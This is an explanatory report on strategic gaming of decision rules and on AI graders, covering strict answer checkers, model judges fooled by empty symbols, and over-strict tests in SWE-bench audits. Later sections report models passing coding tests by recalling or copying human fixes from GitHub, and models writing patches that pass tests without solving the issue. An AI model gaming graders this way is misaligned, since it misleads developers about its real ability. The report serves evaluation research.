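In the two-group example, a fixed threshold of 0.9 lets in a member of B with a true score of 0.70 but not one with 0.69. Suppose the institution instead picks the threshold at random, with equal probability, between 0.8 and 1. The person at 0.70 can reach any threshold up to 0.90 and has a 50% chance of acceptance, while the person at 0.69 has a 45% chance.

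The paper proves that this works in general if no small range of thresholds is too likely. The designer limits how likely any small range can be, then uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the most accurate lottery within that limit.

The lottery reduces accuracy more on some data than on others. The paper measures accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections. On credit scores, the lottery reduced the largest difference in treatment between similar people (the difference in acceptance chance per unit of difference in features) from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law student records, used to predict who would pass the bar exam, a comparable improvement lowered the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.545.

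A lottery makes burden less arbitrary but doesn't lower it on average. If each point has a fixed cost, burden grows faster at high thresholds because more people are below them. Draws above the average therefore add more burden than draws below it remove. In the two-group example, the fixed threshold of 0.9 puts an average burden of 0.80 on B's qualified members, and the lottery between 0.8 and 1 raises it to about 0.82.

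The calculation also assumes that people learn which threshold the institution has drawn before they decide whether to game. If they had to decide first, some would spend money on gaming and still miss the threshold.

### Finding out how people really respond

Institutions may also be imposing burden for no benefit, because they expect more gaming than takes place. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, designing against perfect gamers produces the most burdensome rule.

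In the worked example with evenly spread likelihoods, suppose a share p of people respond perfectly and the others never change anything. If willingness to game is unrelated to merit, the most accurate threshold is 0.5 + p/4. An institution that expects everyone to game will therefore choose 0.75. If only a quarter do, the most accurate threshold is about 0.56. Lowering the threshold to that level would raise accuracy from 70.3% to 73.8% and cut the burden from 0.56 to 0.24.

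This is the most attractive way to lower burden, since the institution gives up nothing. But it depends on good information about behaviour, and the Kenyan experiment showed that people are bad at guessing how easily others can change what an app measures. A cheaper check than an experiment is to see whether scores pile up on the qualifying side of the threshold, as they did in Colombia. A smooth distribution doesn't prove that nobody games the rule, because people who are unsure of it may overshoot or fall short. The share of gamers can also grow as people learn how a rule works, so an institution would have to keep checking.

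### Keeping the threshold secret

If people game a rule because they know it, an institution might try keeping it secret. With perfect secrecy in the 50-to-60 example, nobody would know what to aim for, so the institution could leave the threshold at 50, and Ada, Ben and Cora would all get in without any added burden.

Secrets leak, however, and after a partial leak only some applicants know the threshold. If the institution responds by raising it to 60, informed applicants with true scores in the fifties can game their way up to it. Uninformed ones stay at their true scores, like Cora, and lose their places without knowing that they needed to do anything. When scores are evenly spread and fewer than half of applicants know the threshold, the institution makes fewer mistakes by leaving it at 50 and accepting that some people will cheat their way in.

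Secrecy also makes applicants harder to predict, because they are unsure of the rule. Hikri and Rosenfeld cite Ghalme and colleagues' *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) for this point. Publishing a rule can therefore help the institution as well as the applicants, because the institution can then plan for their response.

Hikri and Rosenfeld study a middle course, in which the institution reveals part of the truth. For instance, it might announce that the threshold is from 50 to 60 when it is 50. Their model assumes that people game only if they can be certain of success, so anyone who games will aim for 60. An applicant with a true score of 49 would need 11 points, which is too many, so nobody below 50 tries. Ada still takes on a burden of 0.5 to be certain, as she did when the threshold was publicly 60. But Ben and Cora, who stay at 55, now get in.

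Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that hiding a threshold within a range has the same effect on decisions as making gaming more expensive. The effect may not last, because applicants can work out that the institution does best by choosing 50. Past decisions will confirm it, since people with scores in the fifties keep getting in. Once applicants expect 50, everyone from 40 upwards can game again. Some applicants may not be cautious even before then. One with a true score of 45 who believes the threshold is probably 50 may well spend 0.5 on the chance of getting in.

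### Announcing several possible rules

The institution can also announce several quite different rules and say that it will use one of them. Hikri and Rosenfeld give the example of a firm whose coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. A candidate who wants to be sure of passing has to prepare for both.

They define burden as the average cost for qualified people to satisfy every rule in the set. Adding a rule to a given set can only raise burden or leave it unchanged, because qualified people must satisfy one more rule. But an institution that is allowed a larger set may choose different rules, which can lower burden.

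Suppose applicants are qualified if they score at least 40 on an exam and at least 50 on an essay. Everyone who scores 50 or more on the exam also has a good essay, and bad essays score around 20. Raising either score by one point costs 0.1. The institution can judge people by only one score at a time.

If the evaluator publishes an exam threshold of 50, everyone with a score in the forties can game the exam to get in, including those with bad essays. A public threshold of 60 keeps all of them out, qualified or not, but forces people with scores in the fifties to game the exam to get in.

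Now suppose the institution announces that it will require either 50 on the exam or 50 on the essay, without saying which, but actually uses the exam. Applicants with exam scores in the forties and good essays raise their exam scores to 50 and get in. Those with bad essays would need about 30 more points on the essay to be certain of admission, so they give up. A qualified applicant with 55 on the exam bears no burden, compared with 0.5 under the public threshold of 60. The burden falls because the possible essay requirement discourages unqualified applicants, which lets the institution lower the exam threshold.

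A public rule requiring 50 on both would have worked just as well in this case. The secrecy helped only because the institution could not openly combine the two marks.

The same consideration applies to Hikri and Rosenfeld's test on artificial data, where the public rule has to be a single straight line.

| Rule | Accuracy when people game | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, designed without gaming in mind | 62.9% | Very low |
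| One public rule, designed against gaming | 88.4% | Very high |
| Two possible rules | 94.5% | Not reported |
| Three possible rules | 99.2% | Very low |

The rule designed without gaming in mind errs by accepting unqualified people. When there are three possible rules, the institution actually applies this one, and the other two are there to deter unqualified people. The test therefore shows that uncertainty can replace a strict threshold, but not that it works better than a more flexible public rule.

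Too much uncertainty can increase the burden. In a second test, with qualified and unqualified people drawn from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions, accuracy generally rose with the number of possible rules, up to seven, while burden fell at first and then rose moderately. Hikri and Rosenfeld suggest that a regulator could limit the number of possible rules to the level at which burden is lowest. An unregulated institution could create much more uncertainty, for example by announcing a rule and its exact opposite as the two possibilities. Nobody could satisfy both, so nobody would game, but applicants would also have no way to make sure they got in.

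A test on real data used census records from Alabama to predict whether people had a job, with simulated gaming. The institution announced a range for the weight of each feature instead of a list of rules. The test compared two methods. One designed the rule and the ranges together, while the other took a rule designed to be public and only made its description vaguer.

When the institution could hide only a little, designing the rule and its public description together brought no improvement. As the permitted ranges widened, joint design became more accurate, then levelled off because it stopped using the extra width. The hardened rule with a vaguer description became less accurate and was soon no better than a coin toss. It also generally imposed a much higher burden. An institution that keeps its hardened rule and only discloses less about it can therefore make more mistakes and increase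 the burden.

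## Do strict answer checkers reject correct AI answers?

Automatic graders judge much of what AI systems produce. A grader can be a program, a set of software tests or another AI model. Developers publish scores based on its verdicts and also use the verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples answers to a question and gets a reward whenever a grader accepts one, which makes similar answers more likely. Graders face the same problem as lenders, because a grader strict enough to stop models from getting bad work accepted may also reject good work.

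### From applicants to outputs

When a grader checks AI answers, an output that solves the task as intended corresponds to an honest agent, and gaming means getting the grader to accept an output that doesn't. The burden on a correct answer is either extra attempts or the effort of putting it in the form the grader expects. If a grader accepts a fraction r of correct answers and its errors are independent, a model has to produce 1/r correct answers on average to get one accepted. That is about 1.1 answers if r is 0.9 and almost 3 if r is 0.35.

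The comparison is limited because applicants in the standard models know the rule, whereas an AI model usually sees the task but not the reference answer or the grader's code. It can gradually learn what the grader accepts from the verdicts it gets in training, but not on a one-off benchmark, where it is like an applicant who doesn't know about the new threshold.

A strict lender requires a higher score, whereas a strict answer checker usually accepts the same answer in fewer written forms. Accepting fewer forms does not necessarily make the verdicts more accurate, so the theorem of Milli and colleagues that accuracy and burden rise together does not apply to answer checkers. Still, a rule cannot become easier to meet if it accepts only part of what it accepted before.

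Answer checkers are often strict by accident. Many reject a correct answer because their programmers didn't foresee that way of writing it.

### How an answer checker works

An answer checker compares a model's final answer with a reference answer by fixed rules. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, describes three steps:

1. Extract: the checker finds the final answer in the response, often by looking for a box that the instructions tell the model to put around it.
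2. Normalise: it removes differences that shouldn't matter, such as extra spaces.
3. Compare: it tests whether the result matches the reference, either as text, as a number within some tolerance, or with algebra software.

If the reference answer is 1/2 and a model writes "0.5." with a full stop, a checker that compares text will reject it. A checker that compares numbers will accept it only if an earlier step has removed the full stop. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3.

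An answer checker evaluates only the final answer, so it can reject a correct answer for unconventional notation but not for unconventional reasoning. A model that reaches 1/2 by a new method is still marked correct if it writes the answer in the usual way.

### Why developers preferred fixed rules

Fixed rules take little compute to run and need no human marking. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that developers have also widely assumed these rules are hard to game. A model normally has to produce the right answer to satisfy a rule that looks for a match with the reference. A model acting as a judge can recognise more ways of writing an answer, but it can also be fooled. The survey cites judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

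Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested this weakness by pairing 471 maths problems with 13 kinds of fake answer, including gibberish and empty symbols such as a lone bracket. One small judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted 44.4% of the empty symbols. Larger judges generally did better. Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4%, although the maths-specialised version of the same size accepted 18.9%. Two judges trained to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning first accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of fake.

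So developers had good reason to distrust model judges, at least the kind that reason before giving a verdict.

### What fixed rules reject

Huang and colleagues also measured how many correct answers fixed rules reject. They took 1,000 questions from each of four maths training sets, collected answers from several models and had GPT-4o label each answer by comparing it with the reference. Two people checked a sample of the labels and nearly always agreed with them. The researchers then ran three popular checkers on the answers of a strong open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

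In maths, all three checkers had a precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) of at least 0.99. Their recall (the share of correct answers that they accept) was much lower.

| Checker | Recall, average of four maths sets | Recall, hardest maths set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

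One question asked for an angle, and a checker rejected 45° where the reference answer was π/4. Another rejected answer was the full formula for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, where the reference used the standard shorthand.

VERL's checker mostly compares text, while the other two can interpret mathematical typesetting. Its extra strictness lowers average recall by 6 points compared with Qwen-Math's checker without improving precision, which is 1.00 to two decimal places for both.

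The science questions covered fields such as physics and finance, where answers come in more varied forms. Even the best checker rejected 42% of correct answers. If errors were independent, a model would need an average of 1.7 correct answers to get one accepted by that checker, and 2.9 with VERL's.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers that one checker had rejected were correct. This is not the checker's false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that it rejects.

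### A fixed rule against a model judge

A model judge, though more flexible than a fixed rule, rejected more correct answers on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Gupta and Joshi report, from experiments by Cai and colleagues, that the fixed rule had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while the model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

At those rates, given 300 correct answers and 200 wrong ones, the rule would accept about 269 of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. The judge would accept about 251 correct answers and 67 wrong ones, so roughly a fifth of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

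The strict rule accepts fewer wrong answers than the judge and also rejects fewer correct ones. In models of strategic classification, an institution that lowers its threshold accepts more deserving applicants but also more undeserving ones. Replacing a rule with a judge changes the method of evaluation rather than just the threshold, so it can increase both kinds of error.

On the hardest maths set that Huang and colleagues used, a judge model trained to compare answers accepted 95.8% of correct answers (its recall), against 87.7% for the Hugging Face rule. Its precision was slightly lower, with 98.0% of the answers it accepted being correct, against 98.8% for the rule. Qwen2.5-7B, a judge with no such training, did about as well as the rule. None of the answers came from a model that had learned to fool the judge, so these figures are a best case for the judges.

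Model graders can also err towards rejecting answers. Gupta and Joshi mention that AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones in a test with artificially corrupted solutions. They conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model.

### Full stops and line breaks

The figures from Huang and colleagues depend on labels from GPT-4o. Xin avoided the need for a labeller by rewriting reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. If a checker accepts ½ but rejects ½ followed by a full stop, it has made a mistake, and nobody has to judge whether the answer was right.

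Xin applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and ran four checkers on the results, which produced 307,420 verdicts. Xin designed some of the rewritings to change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to a number, to test whether the checkers would accept wrong answers. Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker was supposed to handle that kind of rewriting.

| Checker | Correct rewrites accepted | Share of its failures due to spaces and punctuation | Off-by-one answers accepted |
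|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text rules | 95.2% | 50.3% | 0% |
| Text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 17.5% | 16.0% |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9% | 93.0% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 74.1% | 0% |

Spaces and punctuation caused about two thirds of the failures. The last two rows show the same software with different settings, which gave different results on 49.9% of the correct rewrites.

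Such strictness does not make the checkers harder to game. Wrong answers are no more likely than right ones to end in a full stop, so rejecting answers for that reason does not help keep wrong ones out. The checkers that accepted the most and the fewest correct rewrites were both among the three that rejected every off-by-one answer. Unlike the Stackelberg threshold, which burdens qualified applicants to reduce mistakes, this strictness rejects correct answers with no benefit to anyone.

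The checker that accepted off-by-one answers did so because it allows an error of one part in ten thousand. It accepts 10,001, for example, when the reference is 10,000. It rejected all off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all of them when it was 10,000 or more. It never judged a correct rewrite to be wrong, but it sometimes crashed or otherwise returned no verdict, so it needs a repair rather than a more lenient rule.

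The acceptance rates do not measure how many of a real model's correct answers a checker would reject. Models don't produce all these rewritings equally often, and about two fifths of the reference answers were artificial ones that Xin added to cover rare notation. Without those artificial answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

But a checker's quirks can greatly change the scores that real outputs receive. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports that changing only the checker could move the MATH-500 score of Qwen3 base models by about 80 percentage points. Recognising equivalent expressions, such as 0.5 and 1/2, raised one model's score by about 18 points. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so they probably stray from the expected format more than finished products do.

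### Why trying again may not help

If a checker's errors are independent, a model whose correct answer is rejected can try again. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), a second paper by Xin, tests this on real answers from Qwen2.5 models. GRPO is a training method that compares a group of answers to the same question. Errors within a group were correlated, at 0.53 for a small model and 0.66 for a larger one.

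A checker that rejects 10% of correct answers would reject both of two correct answers to the same question 1% of the time if its errors were independent, but almost 6% of the time if they had a correlation of 0.53. The errors are probably correlated because a model tends to write its answer to a given question the same way each time, so a form that the checker can't parse will fail repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi caution that differences in difficulty between questions may explain part of the correlation.

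A strict checker therefore adds no burden on most questions, but on a few it may reject nearly every correct answer a model gives. Switching checkers may only shift the errors to other kinds of answers, because in a comparison with 5,556 human labels, no checker was the most accurate for every category of answer.

### Hard problems

Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which GPT-4o, grading without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Because GPT-4o was not acting as a strict answer checker, this result is not evidence that strict grading hurts the most capable systems.

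In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models attempt more than 4,400 problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, 64 times each. They defined a problem's difficulty by how often the models got it right. The same models then judged the answers. Most recognised correct answers less often as problems got harder, while their ability to spot wrong answers showed no clear trend.

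Zhou and colleagues found that graders often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. A grader that gets the problem wrong then rejects a correct answer because the two answers don't match. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false negatives contained such a mistake, which leaves most of them unexplained. Some of the unexplained rejections may be reasonable. The study counts an answer as correct if its final result is right, and on very hard multiple-choice questions, some right results will be lucky guesses backed by bad reasoning.

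A grader without a reference answer is least reliable on problems it can't solve, which are the problems where a stronger system has most to contribute. Yet the graders in the study accepted correct answers from stronger models slightly more often than those from weaker models. However, Zhou and colleagues made this comparison using only problems that every model had solved at least once, which leaves out the problems that only strong models can solve.

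In maths, a Qwen2.5-72B grader accepted 83% of the wrong answers from Qwen3-32B, but only 32% of those from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make arithmetic slips. Strong models more often miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, and in this setting the grader accepts consistent work whether or not it is correct.

Fixed rules that compare answers with a reference show a milder version of the same pattern. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face checker accepted, on average, 92% of correct answers from models that reason at length, well below its rate for weaker models. The stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers the rules misjudge more often.

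Some graders without a reference answer are lenient even on hard problems. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model that graded its own answers to olympiad problems rejected few of the correct ones, but it also rejected only 9–13% of the wrong ones. A model that checks its answer by solving the problem again often repeats its mistake.

Zhou and colleagues sorted problems by difficulty but did not sort solutions by how unusual they were. Their results suggest that a grader will struggle with work beyond its own ability, but they don't show that it penalises originality, because a hard problem may have a standard solution and an easy one may have an odd but correct solution.

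### Unfamiliar proofs

Proofs are a better test of originality, because the grader has to read the reasoning. *RefGrader* (2025) points out that even a capable grading model may be able to solve a problem one way but not by the approach a given solution takes, and then it can't easily tell how much progress an incomplete solution has made. Models given several reference solutions graded substantially better.

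The most direct evidence of a penalty for unusual reasoning comes from the grading of students' work. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) compared a language model's marks with those of human teaching assistants. The model sometimes gave a submission a lower mark because the student's approach was very different from the instructor's. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course's conventions allowed them to skip. On a late part of one problem, graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed about the quality of 93% of solutions, while the model agreed with either group on only 33%. But much of the overall disagreement had other causes. The model often found a real mistake and judged it more severely than the assistants did.

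*When LLMs Help -- and Hurt* shows that graders can penalise an unfamiliar approach, but not how often they do. Measuring the frequency would require pairs of equally good proofs of the same statement, one conventional and one unconventional, so that only the approach could explain a difference in marks.

AI-written proofs can also lose marks for how they are presented. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes the mistakes of a grader called ProofGrader. Models often abandon an approach and start again. Human graders mark the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempts and sometimes gave nearly zero to a response that ended in a fully correct proof. In another case, a solution mislabelled one point in a diagram, and the grader treated everything that followed as unproven. A model could easily avoid the first penalty by deleting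 its false starts, but it has no reason to do so without information about the penalty.

Tying a proof grader to a reference solution helps it catch bad work. When ProofGrader had the reference solution and marking scheme for a problem from the Putnam, an American university competition, it found a critical flaw in an AI-written proof and gave it 1 point. Without them, it rated the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7. It is hard to use the reference to detect errors without treating it as the only way to solve the problem. A grading prompt labelled "strict" in *QED-Nano* (2026) tries to do this by requiring a valid argument but allowing different techniques. It tells the grader to treat the reference as an anchor "for sufficiency, not exclusivity".

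Graders can also penalise a solver for correctly pointing out an error in the question. In one problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university-level proofs, the statement to be proved had two directions and one of them was false. Advanced models gave a counterexample, and the graders marked them down for not following instructions. The penalty could be small. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, as a grader, deducted only 0.1 out of 1 because the solver had dismissed the false premise. In another problem, the whole statement was false. Human graders gave 0 to submissions that claimed to prove it, but the model graders missed the flaw and rewarded them.

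## Coding tests that accept only one way of solving the task

A bug usually has several good fixes, and a grader can run each of them, so it is easier to check with coding tasks than with proofs whether a grader rejects correct work for taking a different approach. Many tests of AI coding agents follow the format of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that draws on real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, which is a user's bug report or feature request, that a human programmer has since resolved. The agent gets the issue and the code from before the human fix, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

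The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. The other set passes on the old code and must still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets.

The tests for a fix usually come from the same change as the fix. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that programmers mostly wrote these tests to confirm that one fix works, not to accept every fix that works. A test is over-strict if it rejects correct work because it demands details the task never specified. For example, if the issue leaves the wording of an error message open but the test checks for exact wording, the test will reject a correct patch that words the message differently.

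### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models. By early 2026 progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit that checked whether the remaining failures were the models' fault.

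The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3, an OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks so flawed that they would be extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced one particular implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

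OpenAI chose these tasks because a model struggled with them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such faults are in the whole benchmark, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cautions. But if the engineers were right, 82 of them are flawed, which would be 16.4% of all 500 tasks even if the other 362 had no faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate of only 5–10%.

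### A missing function name

One of the flawed tasks concerns Pyreverse, which draws diagrams of Python code and is part of a program called pylint. Python programmers can label a variable with its type, such as text. A user complained that Pyreverse ignored these labels and asked for diagrams that included them.

The programmer who resolved the issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and the hidden test file begins by importing it by name. An agent could reasonably put the same code in an existing function or give the new one another name, and its diagrams would be just as good.

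When the grader loads the test file, however, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error. None of the tests in that file run, so the patch fails without the grader checking any diagrams.

In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the human fix resolved three issues, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them. OpenAI found that models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

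### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and more detailed instructions. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after the audit it described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement, rating 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task and rated 249 as broken (34.1% of the benchmark). Neither review included a close look at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both figures may be too low.

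Some of the faults were tiny. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Yet the best pass rate on these 731 tasks had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80.3% fails only 144 tasks. Even if every one of those was broken, at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review rated as broken must be among the ones it passed:

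27.4% + 80.3% − 100% = 7.7% of the benchmark

With the engineers' figure of 34.1%, the minimum is 14.4%, or about 105 tasks.

An agent can pass some broken tasks with an incomplete fix because their tests check too little. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if the best model passed all of these tasks, it must also have passed other broken tasks amounting to at least 3.6% of the benchmark, or 5.0% by the engineers' count. The main fault in those was an over-strict test, a missing requirement or a misleading instruction. Such tasks are unfair, but an agent may still pass them if it happens to do what the tests require.

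### Other audits of the same benchmark

OpenAI's models compete on these benchmarks, so it matters whether others find the same faults. Datacurve, a company that sells training data for coding models, published an audit in May 2026 together with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each of SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, had 10 model configurations attempt every task three times, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%. Datacurve's own site gives the SWE-Bench Pro rates as 25% and 8%.

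Datacurve had a commercial interest in the comparison, and its measure is not a true error rate. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a written version of a talk by one of its engineers, notes that the company's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the tests and the judge. Still, the rejection rate is close to the 22% of correct answers that VERL's checker rejected on the hardest maths set.

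A third audit came from Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, and Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on the tasks that automated reviews had flagged. They repaired or dropped 480 of the 731. Just over half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or the computing environment. In 141, the main fault was that the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instructions never stated, and in 15 the instructions contradicted the tests.

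Aggarwal and Hu automated the search for over-strict tasks. Two language models from different developers read each task's description and tests, without seeing the human fix, and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The method flagged a task as over-strict only if both models judged that some would fail. On tasks that humans had already reviewed, it caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

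| Audit of SWE-Bench Pro | Faults that can reject correct work | Tests too weak to reject wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent review | 23.3% of tasks | 4.1% of tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | 24.7% of tasks | 9.4% of tasks |
| Datacurve | 24% of correct patches | 8.5% of wrong patches |
| Dan and colleagues | 21.3% of tasks | 4.7% of tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 35% of tasks | Not examined |

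Both OpenAI and Dan et al. count each task under its main fault, and the row for Dan et al. leaves out faults in the grading software. Although the audits used different methods, they put the share of tasks that can reject correct work between about a fifth and a third. The audits are less reliable at finding weak tests, because these are hard to notice until someone writes a wrong patch that passes.

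### How much correct work the tests reject

An over-strict test may still accept most correct patches if most programmers would make the choice it requires. To measure the effect, Aggarwal and Hu looked at the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. On average, these solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but that does not explain the gap. Among tasks that human reviewers expected to take under 15 minutes, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

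They then had a language model loosen the flagged tests, but only where the issue left a detail open. The human fix still had to pass and the original faulty code still had to fail. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix, 61% now passed.

Not all of those patches are correct, since loosening any test lets more patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of previously failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. So 61% is an upper limit on the share of patches that deserved to pass, though the gap between 61% and 29% suggests that many did.

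In one case, agents failed the tests because they followed the instructions. A user filed an issue asking for pylint to store its data in a standard location that the issue named, instead of a hidden folder in the home directory. The hidden test required a different location, the folder for temporary cached files. None of the 30 submissions passed, but all 30 did once the test accepted other sensible locations. Retrying would not have helped, because a careful reading of the issue leads to the same rejected answer each time.

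### Who gets past an inflated bar

To pass an over-strict test, an agent must write a working fix that also matches a detail it was never told. Skill at the task produces the fix, but the agent can match the detail by correctly guessing what the grader checks for or by having seen the answer before.

One way to separate these is to state the hidden requirement and see which agents pass. In a task from a security scanner called vuls, agents had to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, they reported "Sample.app", while the test expected "Sample". The instructions didn't say to drop the ending. After Dan and colleagues added that requirement and left the test unchanged, all five systems solved the task, which no earlier configuration had done. They repaired the instructions for 27 tasks, including 18 that no earlier configuration had solved. All frontier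 systems now solve 15 of the 27.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) ran a similar check on training tasks, using the same model throughout. After the researchers added the missing requirements to 154 tasks, the model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts at each task. Its results on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. The model could already do more of the work than its scores suggested, and lacked only information about what the grader required.

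Guessing what a test expects is partly a skill. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged a few tasks that human reviewers had considered fair, because the tests required details such as a particular list order or error message wording. Nearly all the top submissions passed those tests anyway. An agent that studies the surrounding code and follows its conventions will make more of the expected choices, and the project's maintainers would probably prefer its patches too. But an agent can't infer from conventions that a function must be called `get_annotation`.

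Prior exposure to a project's code can help a model pass tests that accept only one solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, a later model than o3, had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which matches Django's published release notes. It implemented the parameter because it expected hidden tests to check for it.

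This one example does not show that memory explains all 31 passes, some of which may have been good guesses. But memory could have helped models from all three developers. OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each could reproduce specific details of some human fixes. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word.

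An agent with internet access can look up a fix instead of remembering it. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model had copied the human fix from GitHub, the site that hosts these projects, on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

Exposure can distort a comparison between models even when most tests are fair. Suppose two models can each fix 90% of the bugs in a benchmark, and 23% of the tasks have over-strict tests that require a hidden detail. Both models guess that detail 30% of the time, but the second also remembers it in half of the remaining cases. The first model scores 75.5% and the second 82.8%. Although the models are equally good at fixing bugs, the gap of about 7 points is larger than the rise in the best SWE-bench Verified score over the six months before OpenAI's audit.

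The second model is like the advantaged group that Hu and colleagues describe, which reaches a raised threshold more easily for reasons unrelated to merit. Real rankings seem sensitive to such advantages. If every patch that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests counted as correct, 28 of the 30 top submissions would change rank, some by as many as 10 places. These figures are again an upper limit on the effect, and they don't distinguish submissions that guessed from those that remembered.

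### When designers harden the tests

The tests described so far were too strict by accident, because programmers wrote them for their own projects and weren't trying to keep out bad work by AI. But benchmark designers have a reason to make them stricter on purpose, since the same tests also accept wrong patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the issue. With one model, the tests on 22.4% of the tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the human fix. With a stronger model, the figure was 57.8%.

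A different patch is not always wrong. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the figures to 8.2% and 21.8%. Tests can still accept wrong patches after a benchmark's instructions are repaired. In a sample of 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2, Rajan found 23 that did.

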